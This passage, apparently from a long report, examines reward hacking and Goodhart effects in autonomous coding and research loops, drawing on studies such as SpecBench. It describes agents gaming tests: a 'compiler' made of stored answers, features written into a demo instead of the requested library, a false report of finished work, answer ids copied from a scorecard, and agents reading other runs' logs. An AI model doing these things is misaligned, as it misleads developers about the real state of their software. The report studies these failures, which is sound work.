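These figures assume that half of all proposals raise the score, but that share varies a lot in real loops. Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in 700 attempts, or 3%. In the first study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 started from an almost empty program and kept 89 of 106 changes, or 84%. When few proposals pass, those that do are unusually good for the score and, if the correlation is negative, unusually bad for readability. In the model, with proposals neutral for readability on average, each kept change lowers readability by about 0.69 at a 3% pass rate, compared with 0.24 at 50%. Twenty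 changes at the 3% rate would lower it by about 14. At an 84% pass rate, each kept change lowers it by about 0.09.

The correlation of −0.3 is an assumption, and for a neglected program it could well be positive, because deleting redundant work makes code both faster and shorter. VentureBeat mentions one user who ran autoresearch on a Mac Mini overnight and concluded that "the model got better by getting simpler". But once the agent has removed the obvious waste, more of the remaining speedups involve giving something up, so a correlation that starts out positive may turn negative as the search goes on.

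An average score can also hide differences between the cases it covers. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that found a mechanism that worked but made results worse for boreal regions, the cold northern forests. Someone who sees only the overall score can't tell that outcome from an improvement in every region.

Developers can try to limit complexity through the instructions. Askarbekuly and colleagues told their agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. That helps only when solutions tie, which is rare when the score has many decimal places. Otherwise, a tiny gain outweighs any amount of extra complexity. nanochat's maintainers use a stronger check. Before merging a record-breaking change, they weigh the improvement against whether the code is "gnarly", bloated or too esoteric. The `if` line makes no such check, so the quality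 of the code depends on somebody looking at it afterwards.

### Gains that are only noise

So far the score has been exact, but most benchmark scores vary between runs. A program's running time changes slightly, and a model trained twice from the same code comes out slightly different. Karpathy trained the same model seven times with the same command, and the scores ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765. Four of the runs passed the threshold for matching GPT-2, which was 0.256525, and three failed. nanochat therefore also reports validation bits per byte, which varies less when the data stays the same.

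If an agent proposes 100 changes that do not affect speed, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%, the best change will look about 2.5% faster on average. This is because the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations.

The pseudocode at the start of this section would keep about four of the 100 useless changes, each because it set a new record. It stores the best score and never measures it again, so a lucky timing remains the score to beat. That makes further false gains less likely, but it can also block a real improvement of 1%. Timing the current best again for each comparison removes this obstacle, but half of the useless changes then pass. The log would list about 50 gains averaging 1.1%, which add up to roughly 56%, even though the program runs exactly as fast as before.

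Some harmful changes pass too. If a change makes the program 1% slower and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1%, the change passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the program appears about 0.5% faster on average. Hu and Tang (2026) prove in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that if every proposal is slightly harmful by the same amount, and the loop draws new test cases each time, the loop's real performance steadily declines while every kept change shows a measured gain.

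Hu and Tang tested a loop that rewrites instructions for a language model, not code. In the main study, two small Qwen2.5 models classified questions, sorted banking queries or solved school mathematics problems. At each step, a model wrote four new versions of its own instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. When the loop used only 16 items to choose instructions, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by an average of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from none.

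The same thing happened in GEPA, an established tool for improving prompts. When it started from a program it had already optimised and made its choices using 16 items, it reported improvements of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The stricter rules for accepting a change that Hu and Tang tested did not improve complete runs. On the question-classification task, a conventional significance test rejected so many useful changes that the final results were 7 and 12 points worse than with the simple rule. A separate audit, which scored only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items, removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The audit gives the developer a more reliable measure of the gain but doesn't help the loop choose better changes. Hu and Tang did not test coding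 tasks, where the size of the effect could be quite different.

Repeated measurement is more practical for code. In a benchmark run by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents try to train a model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, the agent has to train the model eight times from random seeds it can't change, and the average loss must beat the target by a margin. Averaging eight timings would cut the false 2.5% gain in the example to about 0.9%, but it would take eight times as much computation.

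Luck can also enter through the way an agent implements an idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, compared code selected for its high score with fresh implementations of the same idea, across 31 classification tasks. The selected code was better by only about 0.4 accuracy points, and in one analysis the difference nearly vanished when they removed a single task. Still, a loop that keeps an idea because one implementation scored well may overestimate the idea, since part of that score may be luck.

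### Goodhart's law and its variants

Both kinds of failure are examples of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

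*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. The useless change that looks 2.5% faster is an example of the regressional variant. A score reflects both the goal and noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise, even when the score is the best estimate available.

In the extremal variant, a higher score means a better result in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. Among compilers that people write in the normal way, one that passes more tests is usually better. The "compiler" that looked up stored answers was very different from these, so it passed its visible tests without being a better compiler.

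The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Projects with high test coverage may have fewer bugs because careful teams write more tests. If a loop raises coverage by adding tests that run every line but check nothing, the bugs remain.

The adversarial variant requires someone with a different aim who exploits the measure, such as a company that tunes its product to a public benchmark to sell it. A coding agent that weakens a test fits this variant only if it makes sense to say the agent has an aim, but the developer is left with a broken test either way.

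### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, answers a precise version of the question of whether any proxy is completely safe. It considers two reward functions, one for the goal (the true reward) and one for the proxy. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy, or rule for choosing actions, to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

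The token test from `auth.ts` is hackable in this sense. The bad fix that rejects only 61-minute tokens passes the test, while a much safer version that rejects all tokens over 65 minutes fails because its limit is wrong.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose from all stationary policies, including those that mix actions at random in any proportion, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the goal does. The only exception is when the proxy or the goal rates all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can choose any stationary policy can make that change.

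This result depends on that freedom and on a fixed environment with rewards of a standard form. Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when there are only finitely many policies, or when the agent can't choose at random. A loop that edits programs of limited length chooses from a finite set, so the theorem doesn't show that every test suite is hackable, but it also doesn't give a developer a way to find one that isn't. Hackability means only that a harmful exchange exists, and a loop that makes a few hundred changes may never come across it.

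### How far to push a score

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the damage changes with the amount of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their models are now old, but the experiment is still the standard reference. Human ratings of huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and choosing the one the proxy rated highest.

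The proxy score kept rising. The gold score typically rose at first, reached a peak, and then fell. For the method that picks the best of many answers, the gold score followed this curve closely:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the score declined.

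A coding loop may not follow the same formula, because a test suite is not a learned model of anyone's preferences. But the readability example can produce a similar curve. Suppose the first kept change is worth 10 units to the developer, the second 5, the third 3.3 and so on, because the best improvements are the easiest to find, and each kept change also reduces readability by 0.24 units. Each of the first 40 or so changes is then a net gain for the project and each later one is a net loss, although the score keeps rising throughout. The early gains would be real, and nothing in them would indicate the later losses.

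### When a proxy is safe to optimise

No finite score is safe under unlimited optimisation, but many are safe enough for a particular job. A score is safer when it almost completely defines the job. For example, if the job is to remove an old coding pattern, a text search that finds no remaining uses leaves little unmeasured, provided the code still compiles and its tests pass. A speed benchmark leaves out far more, since it doesn't measure memory use, correctness on unusual inputs or the next developer's time. The speed gains on Liquid, a template engine, and on regex code, which searches text for patterns, hid drawbacks of this kind.

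Karpathy's score was incomplete too, but the harm was limited because the agent couldn't legitimately change the evaluation, it worked in one file of about 630 lines whose changes a person could review, and the result had to hold up on a larger model with a different test. adlrocha argues that bits per byte worked because it was quick to compute and followed real model quality closely enough for the gains to transfer. A developer has to check that a score follows quality this closely, and it can do so for the first 20 improvements but not for the next 200.

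The size of the gain also matters. If repeated runs vary by 1%, an 11% improvement averaged over several runs is convincing, but a 2% improvement picked as the best of 100 is not. An outer loop can enforce this distinction when the agent misses it. In one run described in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, the agent tried to finish with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, and the loop prevented it from stopping.

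A developer needs a separate reason to expect that qualities the score doesn't measure won't decline. The agent may have no access to the relevant code, a guardrail metric may cover the quality, or somebody may read the changes before merging them. If none of these applies, the developer is relying on the changes that raise the score happening not to hurt anything else, and should count on that less the longer the loop runs.

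## Passing the tests without building the system that was asked for

An agent can pass every visible test and still deliver something quite different from what the developer requested. Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench in May 2026 to measure this gap. Its 30 tasks require agents to build whole systems, from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines.

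For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with functions left empty, and the visible tests. Each visible test exercises one feature from the specification. The held-out tests combine several features, as somebody using the finished program would. A reference program for each task passes both sets, which shows that one program can satisfy all the tests. In total, there are about 1,800 visible tests and 2,800 held-out tests.

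After each agent session, the outer loop runs both sets of tests. It uses only the visible score to guide the next step and records the held-out score for later analysis. A program that follows the specification should have a reward hacking gap near zero.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outer loop used AIDE's tree search by default, with a linear chain and the autoresearch rule as alternatives. Each agent session was limited to ten minutes, or twenty on compiler tasks, and a tree search typically finished in two to four hours. They report 2,046 runs costing about $39,000, although their breakdown by agent adds up to 1,912.

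### Near-perfect visible scores

Every leading agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Their held-out scores were lower, and the gap was larger for weaker models. A developer comparing two of these agents by visible pass rate would therefore have seen little difference and might well have chosen the cheaper one.

The gap also tended to be larger on larger projects. The worst-case gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel.

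This trend is a poor guide to any particular project. Its R² is 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. A worst case can also depend on one extreme run. The large tasks differ from the small ones in language as well as size. Seven of the nine smallest are in Python, while eight of the nine largest are in C, where small memory mistakes can crash the whole program. The results give developers good reason to be more suspicious of a perfect score on a big project, but the 27-point figure could easily be different for another set of tasks.

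### A compiler made of stored answers

The largest gaps came from programs that did none of the work, such as the "compiler" that looked up stored answers. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, and saved the correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. When its "compiler" received a program, it computed the program's hash, a short code that identifies a text, and looked for that hash in the table. If it found a match, it produced a program that printed the stored output.

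The table-based solution passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It failed on any program that wasn't in the table, including one that differed from a visible test by a single character.

An earlier version from the same search was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE had both versions available and selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests. An autoresearch loop would have made the same choice. Codex came up with the exploit, but the search would have selected the table over the compiler however the table had been produced.

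Anyone who opened the file would have seen immediately that it contained no compiler. The visible score and the direction of the search did not show this, since a jump from 53% to 97% looks like a breakthrough.

### Database features that worked only alone

Another task is to build a database that supports SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a company stores employees in one table and departments in another, and someone wants a list of departments with more than five employees. The query has to match each employee to a department (`JOIN`), group the employees by department (`GROUP BY`), and drop the groups with five or fewer employees (`HAVING`).

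In the databases that handled each operation with separate code, a query like this failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had brought in from the second table. The separate pieces of code shared no record of which columns existed, what they were called or which table they came from. One such database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Failures of this sort were, unsurprisingly, far more common than deliberate exploits. To build the lookup table, Codex needed a source of correct answers, test inputs that never changed, and a plan with no connection to the specification. An agent can build a disconnected database just by doing the next obvious thing. It sees a failing test for `GROUP BY`, writes code for `GROUP BY`, and moves on to `HAVING` once the test passes.

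The number of combinations makes this worse. Fifteen features need only 15 single-feature tests, but they form 105 pairs, and many real queries use three or four features at once. A program that handles the combinations needs some shared structure, and building it doesn't raise the agent's score on the visible tests.

The keep rule can prevent a later repair. Once a database passes all its visible tests, no new version can score higher. If the agent then rebuilt the program around a shared record of columns, the new version would also score 100%, so an autoresearch loop would discard it.

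### More search and fuller tests

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap in SpecBench, whose standard settings range from 5 to 50 steps. The search rule mattered less than the model's capability. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more search helps only to the extent that the visible tests resemble real use, and that it can otherwise leave the gap unchanged or widen it. In their earlier study of speed optimisation, longer searches produced more false gains.

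The other obvious remedy is to show the agent better tests. One experiment compared three visible test suites: the usual single-feature tests, a suite that also combined features, and a fuller suite whose combinations were about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. The held-out tests stayed the same throughout.

When the agent could see combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The SQL result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests.

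Still, the mixed results help separate two causes of a gap. If the gap shrinks once the agent can see combined tests, the agent was able to combine the features but had no reason to. If the gap stays the same, the combinations were probably too hard for the agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent struggled on the C compiler because the additional tests made conflicting demands on closely connected code. It may also have patched each visible combination separately, as other agents had patched single features, which would raise the visible score but leave the held-out combinations broken.

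### Claude's C Compiler

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which came from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in Rust in early 2026, and it can compile the Linux kernel. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests for the C compiler task and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for the AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points.

Most of the failures of Claude's compiler came from accepting programs it should have rejected. In C it is an error to call a function with three arguments when it takes two, to declare the same variable twice in one block, or to write `break` outside a loop. GCC rejects such programs, but Claude's compiler accepted them silently, so a programmer who made one of these mistakes would get a running program instead of an error message.

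The held-out set contains 299 tests, 61 of which are invalid programs. The compiler passed 83.3% of the tests and failed 50. It passed more than 97% of the valid programs that combine features. If that rate holds for all 238 valid programs, at least 43 of the 50 failures came from the invalid ones.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by a veteran compiler writer, described the same blind spot in February, three months before SpecBench appeared. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the test suite the compiler was developed against, GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 programs, all valid. Shape of Code attributes it to the training data, which is mostly code that compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must catch. Both could be true, since the test suite did nothing to make up for the shortage of invalid programs in the training data.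 A free collection of tests for these rules already exists, but nobody had added it to the loop.

#### How autonomous the work was

The SpecBench paper describes this compiler as the product of "continuous human supervision" and concludes that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. But Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he put 16 agents into a Ralph-style loop and let them work in parallel "without active human intervention". Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. They chose their own tasks, claimed each one by writing a small file, and merged one another's changes.

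Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the description published with the code, reports that a human wrote test cases for Claude to pass but never worked with it interactively to debug the program or comment on its quality.

Carlini worked hard on the tests. He collected good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a continuous integration service with stricter rules against changes that broke existing code. He believes the tests have to be nearly perfect, or "Claude will solve the wrong problem."

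The project was therefore an unattended loop with unusually good tests, and its gap is evidence of what such tests miss. There was very little human review of the code, so the project can't tell us much about the effect of that review.

The quality of the tests probably also explains why the compiler did so well on combined features. Once the agents had passed 99% of the test suites, they moved on to compiling real projects such as SQLite and Redis, and then the Linux kernel. Real programs combine features constantly, but they are all valid C, so compiling hundreds more would not have shown whether the compiler rejects invalid code. The project's own integration tests couldn't have revealed a failure to reject it either. Each one compiles a program, runs it, and compares its output and exit code with the expected ones, and the format has no way to record that compilation should fail.

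Tests that check only a program's output can also miss a compiler optimisation that doesn't work. Shape of Code found code in the compiler for a common optimisation, which calculates a repeated expression only once, but saw no sign of it in the machine code the compiler produced in a few trials. A program prints the same output with or without the optimisation, so the tests pass either way.

The 14.5-point gap may understate how much worse the compiler did on unfamiliar tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the GCC torture suite. These were hidden from the SpecBench agents, but the compiler's developers had used the suite all along. If the compiler passed all 150, as the SpecBench paper implies, it passed about 99 of the remaining 149, or 66%, and the gap on unfamiliar tests was closer to 31 points. Both gaps depend on how many invalid programs the evaluators chose to include.

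#### The limits its makers knew about, and others

Carlini reports several faults in the compiler. Its 16-bit code for starting Linux on an x86 machine came to over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it called GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, and it wasn't a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. Even with every optimisation on, it produced slower code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Its own Rust source code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes frequently broke something else.

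Anthropic's description of the compiler now lists a built-in assembler and linker, and the code has grown from the 100,000 lines Carlini reported to the 186,000 given in the SpecBench paper. Anthropic still advises people not to use the code, because nobody has validated it for correctness. Neither Anthropic's list of known limitations nor the one in Carlini's post mentions that the compiler accepts invalid programs, a flaw that the person writing the tests can easily miss if the tests don't check for it.

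The compiler also made mistakes on valid programs. Regehr (2026) reports that someone tested it with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group that generate random C programs. It miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, silently producing programs that behaved wrongly. This is much worse than the 97% on SpecBench's valid combinations would suggest. These random programs contain odd mixtures of number types that few people would write by hand.

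Regehr then set up his own loop, in which he ran YARPGen until the compiler failed, shrank the failing program to a few lines, and had Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no failures. He then switched to Csmith, which had played no part in the fixes, and about 200,000 of its programs also produced no failures. If the true failure rate on Csmith programs were higher than about 1 in 67,000, a run that long without a failure would have less than a 5% chance.

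There is disagreement about how serious the compiler's flaws were. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, judged that several design choices aimed at passing tests and that the program wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite. Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, also called the project a milestone for the industry. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its tests that it could never handle C in general, but eleven fixes were enough for the part of the language his tools cover. For valid programs, at least, the compiler's structure was sound and its errors were superficial, whereas the SQL databases lacked the necessary structure. His tools generate only valid programs, so they couldn't show whether the compiler would be as easy to fix for invalid ones.

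### Gaming, inability and the size of a gap

The four programs described so far have very different gaps, and the size of the gap doesn't match how good they are:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
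| Real compiler that AIDE passed over | 53% | 43% | 10 |

The compiler that AIDE passed over has the smallest gap, but it fails more than half of the held-out tests. Some AIDE runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because their programs didn't work at all. The held-out pass rate is a better measure than the gap of how well a program works.

A gap between results on weaker and stronger tests also does not show that an agent cheated. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment in which models from the Qwen 3 family solved coding problems and two programs checked the answers, one with deliberate weaknesses and one without. The researchers meant to measure hacking by the difference between the two results. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed because it had too few tests.

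SpecBench is open to the same objection, because its held-out tests are harder than its visible ones by design. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, avoids this problem by drawing both sets of cases from the same pool. When the task was to optimise an existing agent, the chosen version gained 13.1 points on the cases the builder could see and only 1.8 on the held-out cases. Some of the difference may be luck, but in 14 of 25 optimisation runs, the builders had fitted the code to the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had its agent look for keywords and follow a prepared plan for each category of visible task. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out cases.

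A slightly lower score on held-out data is normal even when nothing has gone wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts, and most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The drop was much larger in runs that a model judged to be reward hacking. However, the judge had access to the held-out scores, so this is weaker evidence of a link between large drops and reward hacking than it appears.

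Reading an agent's code may be a better way to find out whether it cheated than running held-out tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model that reviewed the results was highly effective at recognising clear cases of hacking, and held-out tests added very little. Held-out tests are still useful for a large program, however. A reviewer looking for cheating would find nothing to object to in the SQL databases, because every piece of code is a genuine attempt to implement its feature.

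Held-out tests are finite too. SpecBench's own found few faults in how Claude's C Compiler handled valid programs, while random testing found plenty.

### A perfect score for an unused library

A program that passes its tests can also differ from what the developer requested in a way that more tests of the same kind would not expose. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table, a web page component that displays rows and columns. The original used the web framework React, and the agents had to recreate it in another framework, Angular, as a library that other developers could install. The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

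Because a library only runs when an application calls it, the 222 tests ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library for jobs such as sorting rows and resizing columns. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see the names of the ones that failed, but couldn't read the tests' code.

Eleven of those twelve runs used the tests, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. In seven of them, the agent had written the sorting or resizing code directly into the demo, and the library either lacked that feature or contained an unused version of it. The tests couldn't detect this, because the table on the screen behaved correctly.

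To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced a feature in the library with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one Claude run where the demo used the library, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed. In a GPT-5.5 run with the same perfect overall score, all 29 still passed.

Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't reward hacking, since the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. It is reward hacking in the broader sense used here, because the agents got the maximum score without giving the developer a working library. It is harder to tell whether the agents knew what they were doing. One GPT-5.5 run set out to implement "only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But another reported that it had finished the table, including sorting and resizing, when it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Ma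 and colleagues think this kind of report may mean the agent didn't notice that it hadn't built what was asked for.

The instructions made some difference for Claude. When the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, all three Claude runs produced a library that the demo used, but only one of three did when the prompt left that description out. Both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests bypassed the library even when the prompt included it. With three runs per condition and a single task, these results show that the failure happens but not how common it is.

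Hiding the tests wasn't a good solution either. All six runs without them produced real libraries, but each library failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 tests, because the agents had checked their work only with unit tests that never ran the table in a browser. The best results came from the three Claude runs with both the tests and the stricter prompt, which each produced a working library with a perfect score. But in those runs Claude didn't write its own tests or the package file needed to publish the library, although it wrote both in every run without the supplied tests.

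## Memorising the evaluation data

Memorised answers are harder to spot in a program that otherwise works than in the lookup-table "compiler". In July 2026, Askarbekuly and colleagues found memorised answers after giving an autoresearch loop a real job from their own product, a Telegram bot that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. They had accidentally left the agents a loophole.

### The task and the score

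A learner sends the bot a recording, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The program then has to work out which verses the learner recited and which words belong to each. This is difficult because the software gets words wrong and omits Arabic vowel marks, and because learners repeat themselves or start again. The program should also reject recordings that contain no recitation. The researchers had 258 recordings from real users, including four without recitation, and had reviewed the correct answer for each.

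They scored a program by adding three errors:

score = detection error + split error + rejection error

Detection error measures how much the predicted set of verses differs from the correct one. Split error is the share of words that the program puts in the wrong verse, and rejection error is the share of non-recitations that it accepts. Lower scores are better. The agents started from a program that rejected every recording, which scored 2.0.

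An agent could edit its solution but not the scoring script or the instructions. A run lasted at most 30 experiments or one hour. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex used GPT-5.5. Each agent ran three times on the same laptop.

### Where the agents diverged

In the first study, where lower scores were better, Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code averaged 0.078. Codex's worst run beat Claude Code's best, so a developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that Codex had found a much better algorithm.

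All six programs used the same general algorithm. They standardised the spelling, looked for short sequences of words that pointed to a particular chapter, aligned the transcript with that chapter's text while allowing for missing and extra words, and assigned each word to a verse. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, roughly half of Claude's.

Claude stopped at about that point, after 12 or 13 experiments. It called the remaining failures "structurally unwinnable" and refused to write special cases for individual recordings. Codex went on for 16, 22 and 30 experiments and wrote special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript paired with the number of the correct verse. Another merged two verses only when certain words were missing, which was true of only one recording.

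Each verse in the dataset has a six-digit id, so a script could count the ids written into the final code. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. The count is crude because it would also include a legitimate constant, such as the id that marks the start of a chapter. But it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is cheating.

Codex got the answers from the scorecard, which after each experiment listed the recordings the program had got wrong and their correct verse ids. The next experiment used the same recordings, so Codex could improve the score by copying an id into the program. Lower scores are better, and with 254 recitations, correcting one that the program had got completely wrong lowers the score by about 0.008, which is more than Codex's final average.

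Two of Codex's programs, at 0.005 and 0.006, scored better than the answer key. When the researchers submitted their own reviewed answers, they scored about 0.008 instead of a perfect zero because they had labelled two recordings inconsistently.

None of this broke the rules. Nothing in the instructions forbade memorising answers, and Claude's restraint was its own addition.

### The second study

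Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed four things. They gave the agents 151 recordings to work on and held back the other 107, with two non-recitations in each set. They removed the correct answers from the scorecard. They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers wouldn't carry over to it. They also ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the project, without access to other runs.

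None of the six new programs contained a hardcoded id. The table gives their scores, with the last column leaving out the rejection error:

| Run | Experiments | Training score | Held-out score | Held-out detection and split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
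| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The researchers had recorded a prediction that the gap between training and held-out scores would be much larger for Codex than for Claude. On the full score it was, averaging 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. But nearly all of the difference comes from Codex's second run, which accepted one recording that it should have rejected. Without that error, the gaps are about 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

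That one recording matters so much because the rejection error is an average over only two recordings, so one mistake adds 0.5 to the score. Detection and split errors are averages over 105 held-out recitations, so getting one recitation completely wrong adds about 0.02. The researchers call this imbalance a defect of their metric.

Codex did better and more consistently on detection and splitting, averaging 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. But Claude's best run almost equalled Codex's best, and three runs each are too few to establish the size of the difference. Because these were new programs written under new conditions, their success doesn't show that the first study's programs, which were full of memorised ids, would have worked on new recordings.

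Codex kept lowering the training score, but by more general methods. Most of that extra effort seems to have been wasted. Its second run stopped after eight experiments with a training score of 0.045. It detected and split the held-out recitations about as well as the first run, which continued to 0.008. Longer runs can help, though. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, ran newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each. Their average results on hidden tests kept improving throughout the day, although the agents saw only a validation score.

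#### Which change stopped the memorising

All four changes came at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered. An agent that doesn't know about a held-out set has no reason to stop memorising, since memorised answers still improve its training score. Removing the answers from the scorecard took away the source that Codex had used. Telling the agents about the held-out set may have changed how they understood the task. Isolating the runs probably did the least to prevent memorising, but nobody tested that.

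The paper's analysis attributes the end of the memorisation to the whole bundle of changes and recommends an experiment that varies only the disclosure. Its conclusion makes a stronger claim, that "one paragraph of disclosure" ended it. A developer who adds the paragraph but leaves the answers in the scorecard may not get the same result.

#### Information that passed between runs

The researchers isolated the runs because agents had found information that nobody meant to give them. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read the first study's logs and another agent's unfinished solution through project history shared between runs. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, though no later run loaded them. No instruction had forbidden any of this. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs, repeated them, and drew five design rules from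 the incidents.

The six runs of the first study also shared a project history, and the researchers can't rule out that a later run read an earlier one. They argue that copying wouldn't explain the hardcoded ids, since Claude's solution had none to copy. That argument doesn't cover a Codex run that read an earlier Codex run. If that happened, the three Codex results are not fully independent.

#### The program that went into production

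The program with the lowest held-out score came from Codex's third run and replaced a system that the researchers had built by hand over several months. The old system scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings and the new one scored 0.079, so the researchers describe the new one as about ten times better.

Here too, a single recording accounts for most of the difference, because the old system accepted one of the two non-recitations. Leaving out the rejection error, an hour of unattended work still produced a large gain. The score fell from 0.26 to 0.079, about a threefold improvement. Detection accuracy rose from 82.9% to 94.3%, and split accuracy from 91.1% to 97.8%.

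Askarbekuly and colleagues caution that the old system predates the score and that nobody had tuned it for that score. They also note that the months of work were calendar time shared with other jobs, and that no human programmer attempted the task under the agents' conditions. The researchers used the held-out results to choose the winner, so its 0.079 probably makes it look slightly better than it is, but they had also tuned the old system on about 20 of the same recordings, which should have helped it. They deployed the new program with an automatic fallback to the old one.

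The loop also improved the data. Both agents independently reported that one training recording seemed to have the wrong label and declined to fit it. The researchers checked the recording and corrected the label.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

The recitation study found a loophole by accident, in one task. *BAITBENCH*, released in August 2026, contains planted shortcuts in three kinds of machine-learning task, which makes it possible to count how often agents take them. Each agent works in an autoresearch loop to improve its score on a public test set. It gets the training data, the public test set and the scoring script, but not the held-out set.

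In the first kind of task, the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test set. For example, each row might describe a customer's purchase, with an amount that depends partly on the other columns and partly on a personal habit those columns don't reveal. A program can predict the amount very well by looking up what the customer spent before, but this doesn't help with the new customers in the held-out set. In the second kind, every public test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so a program that doesn't use the test answers can't do better than 50% except by luck.

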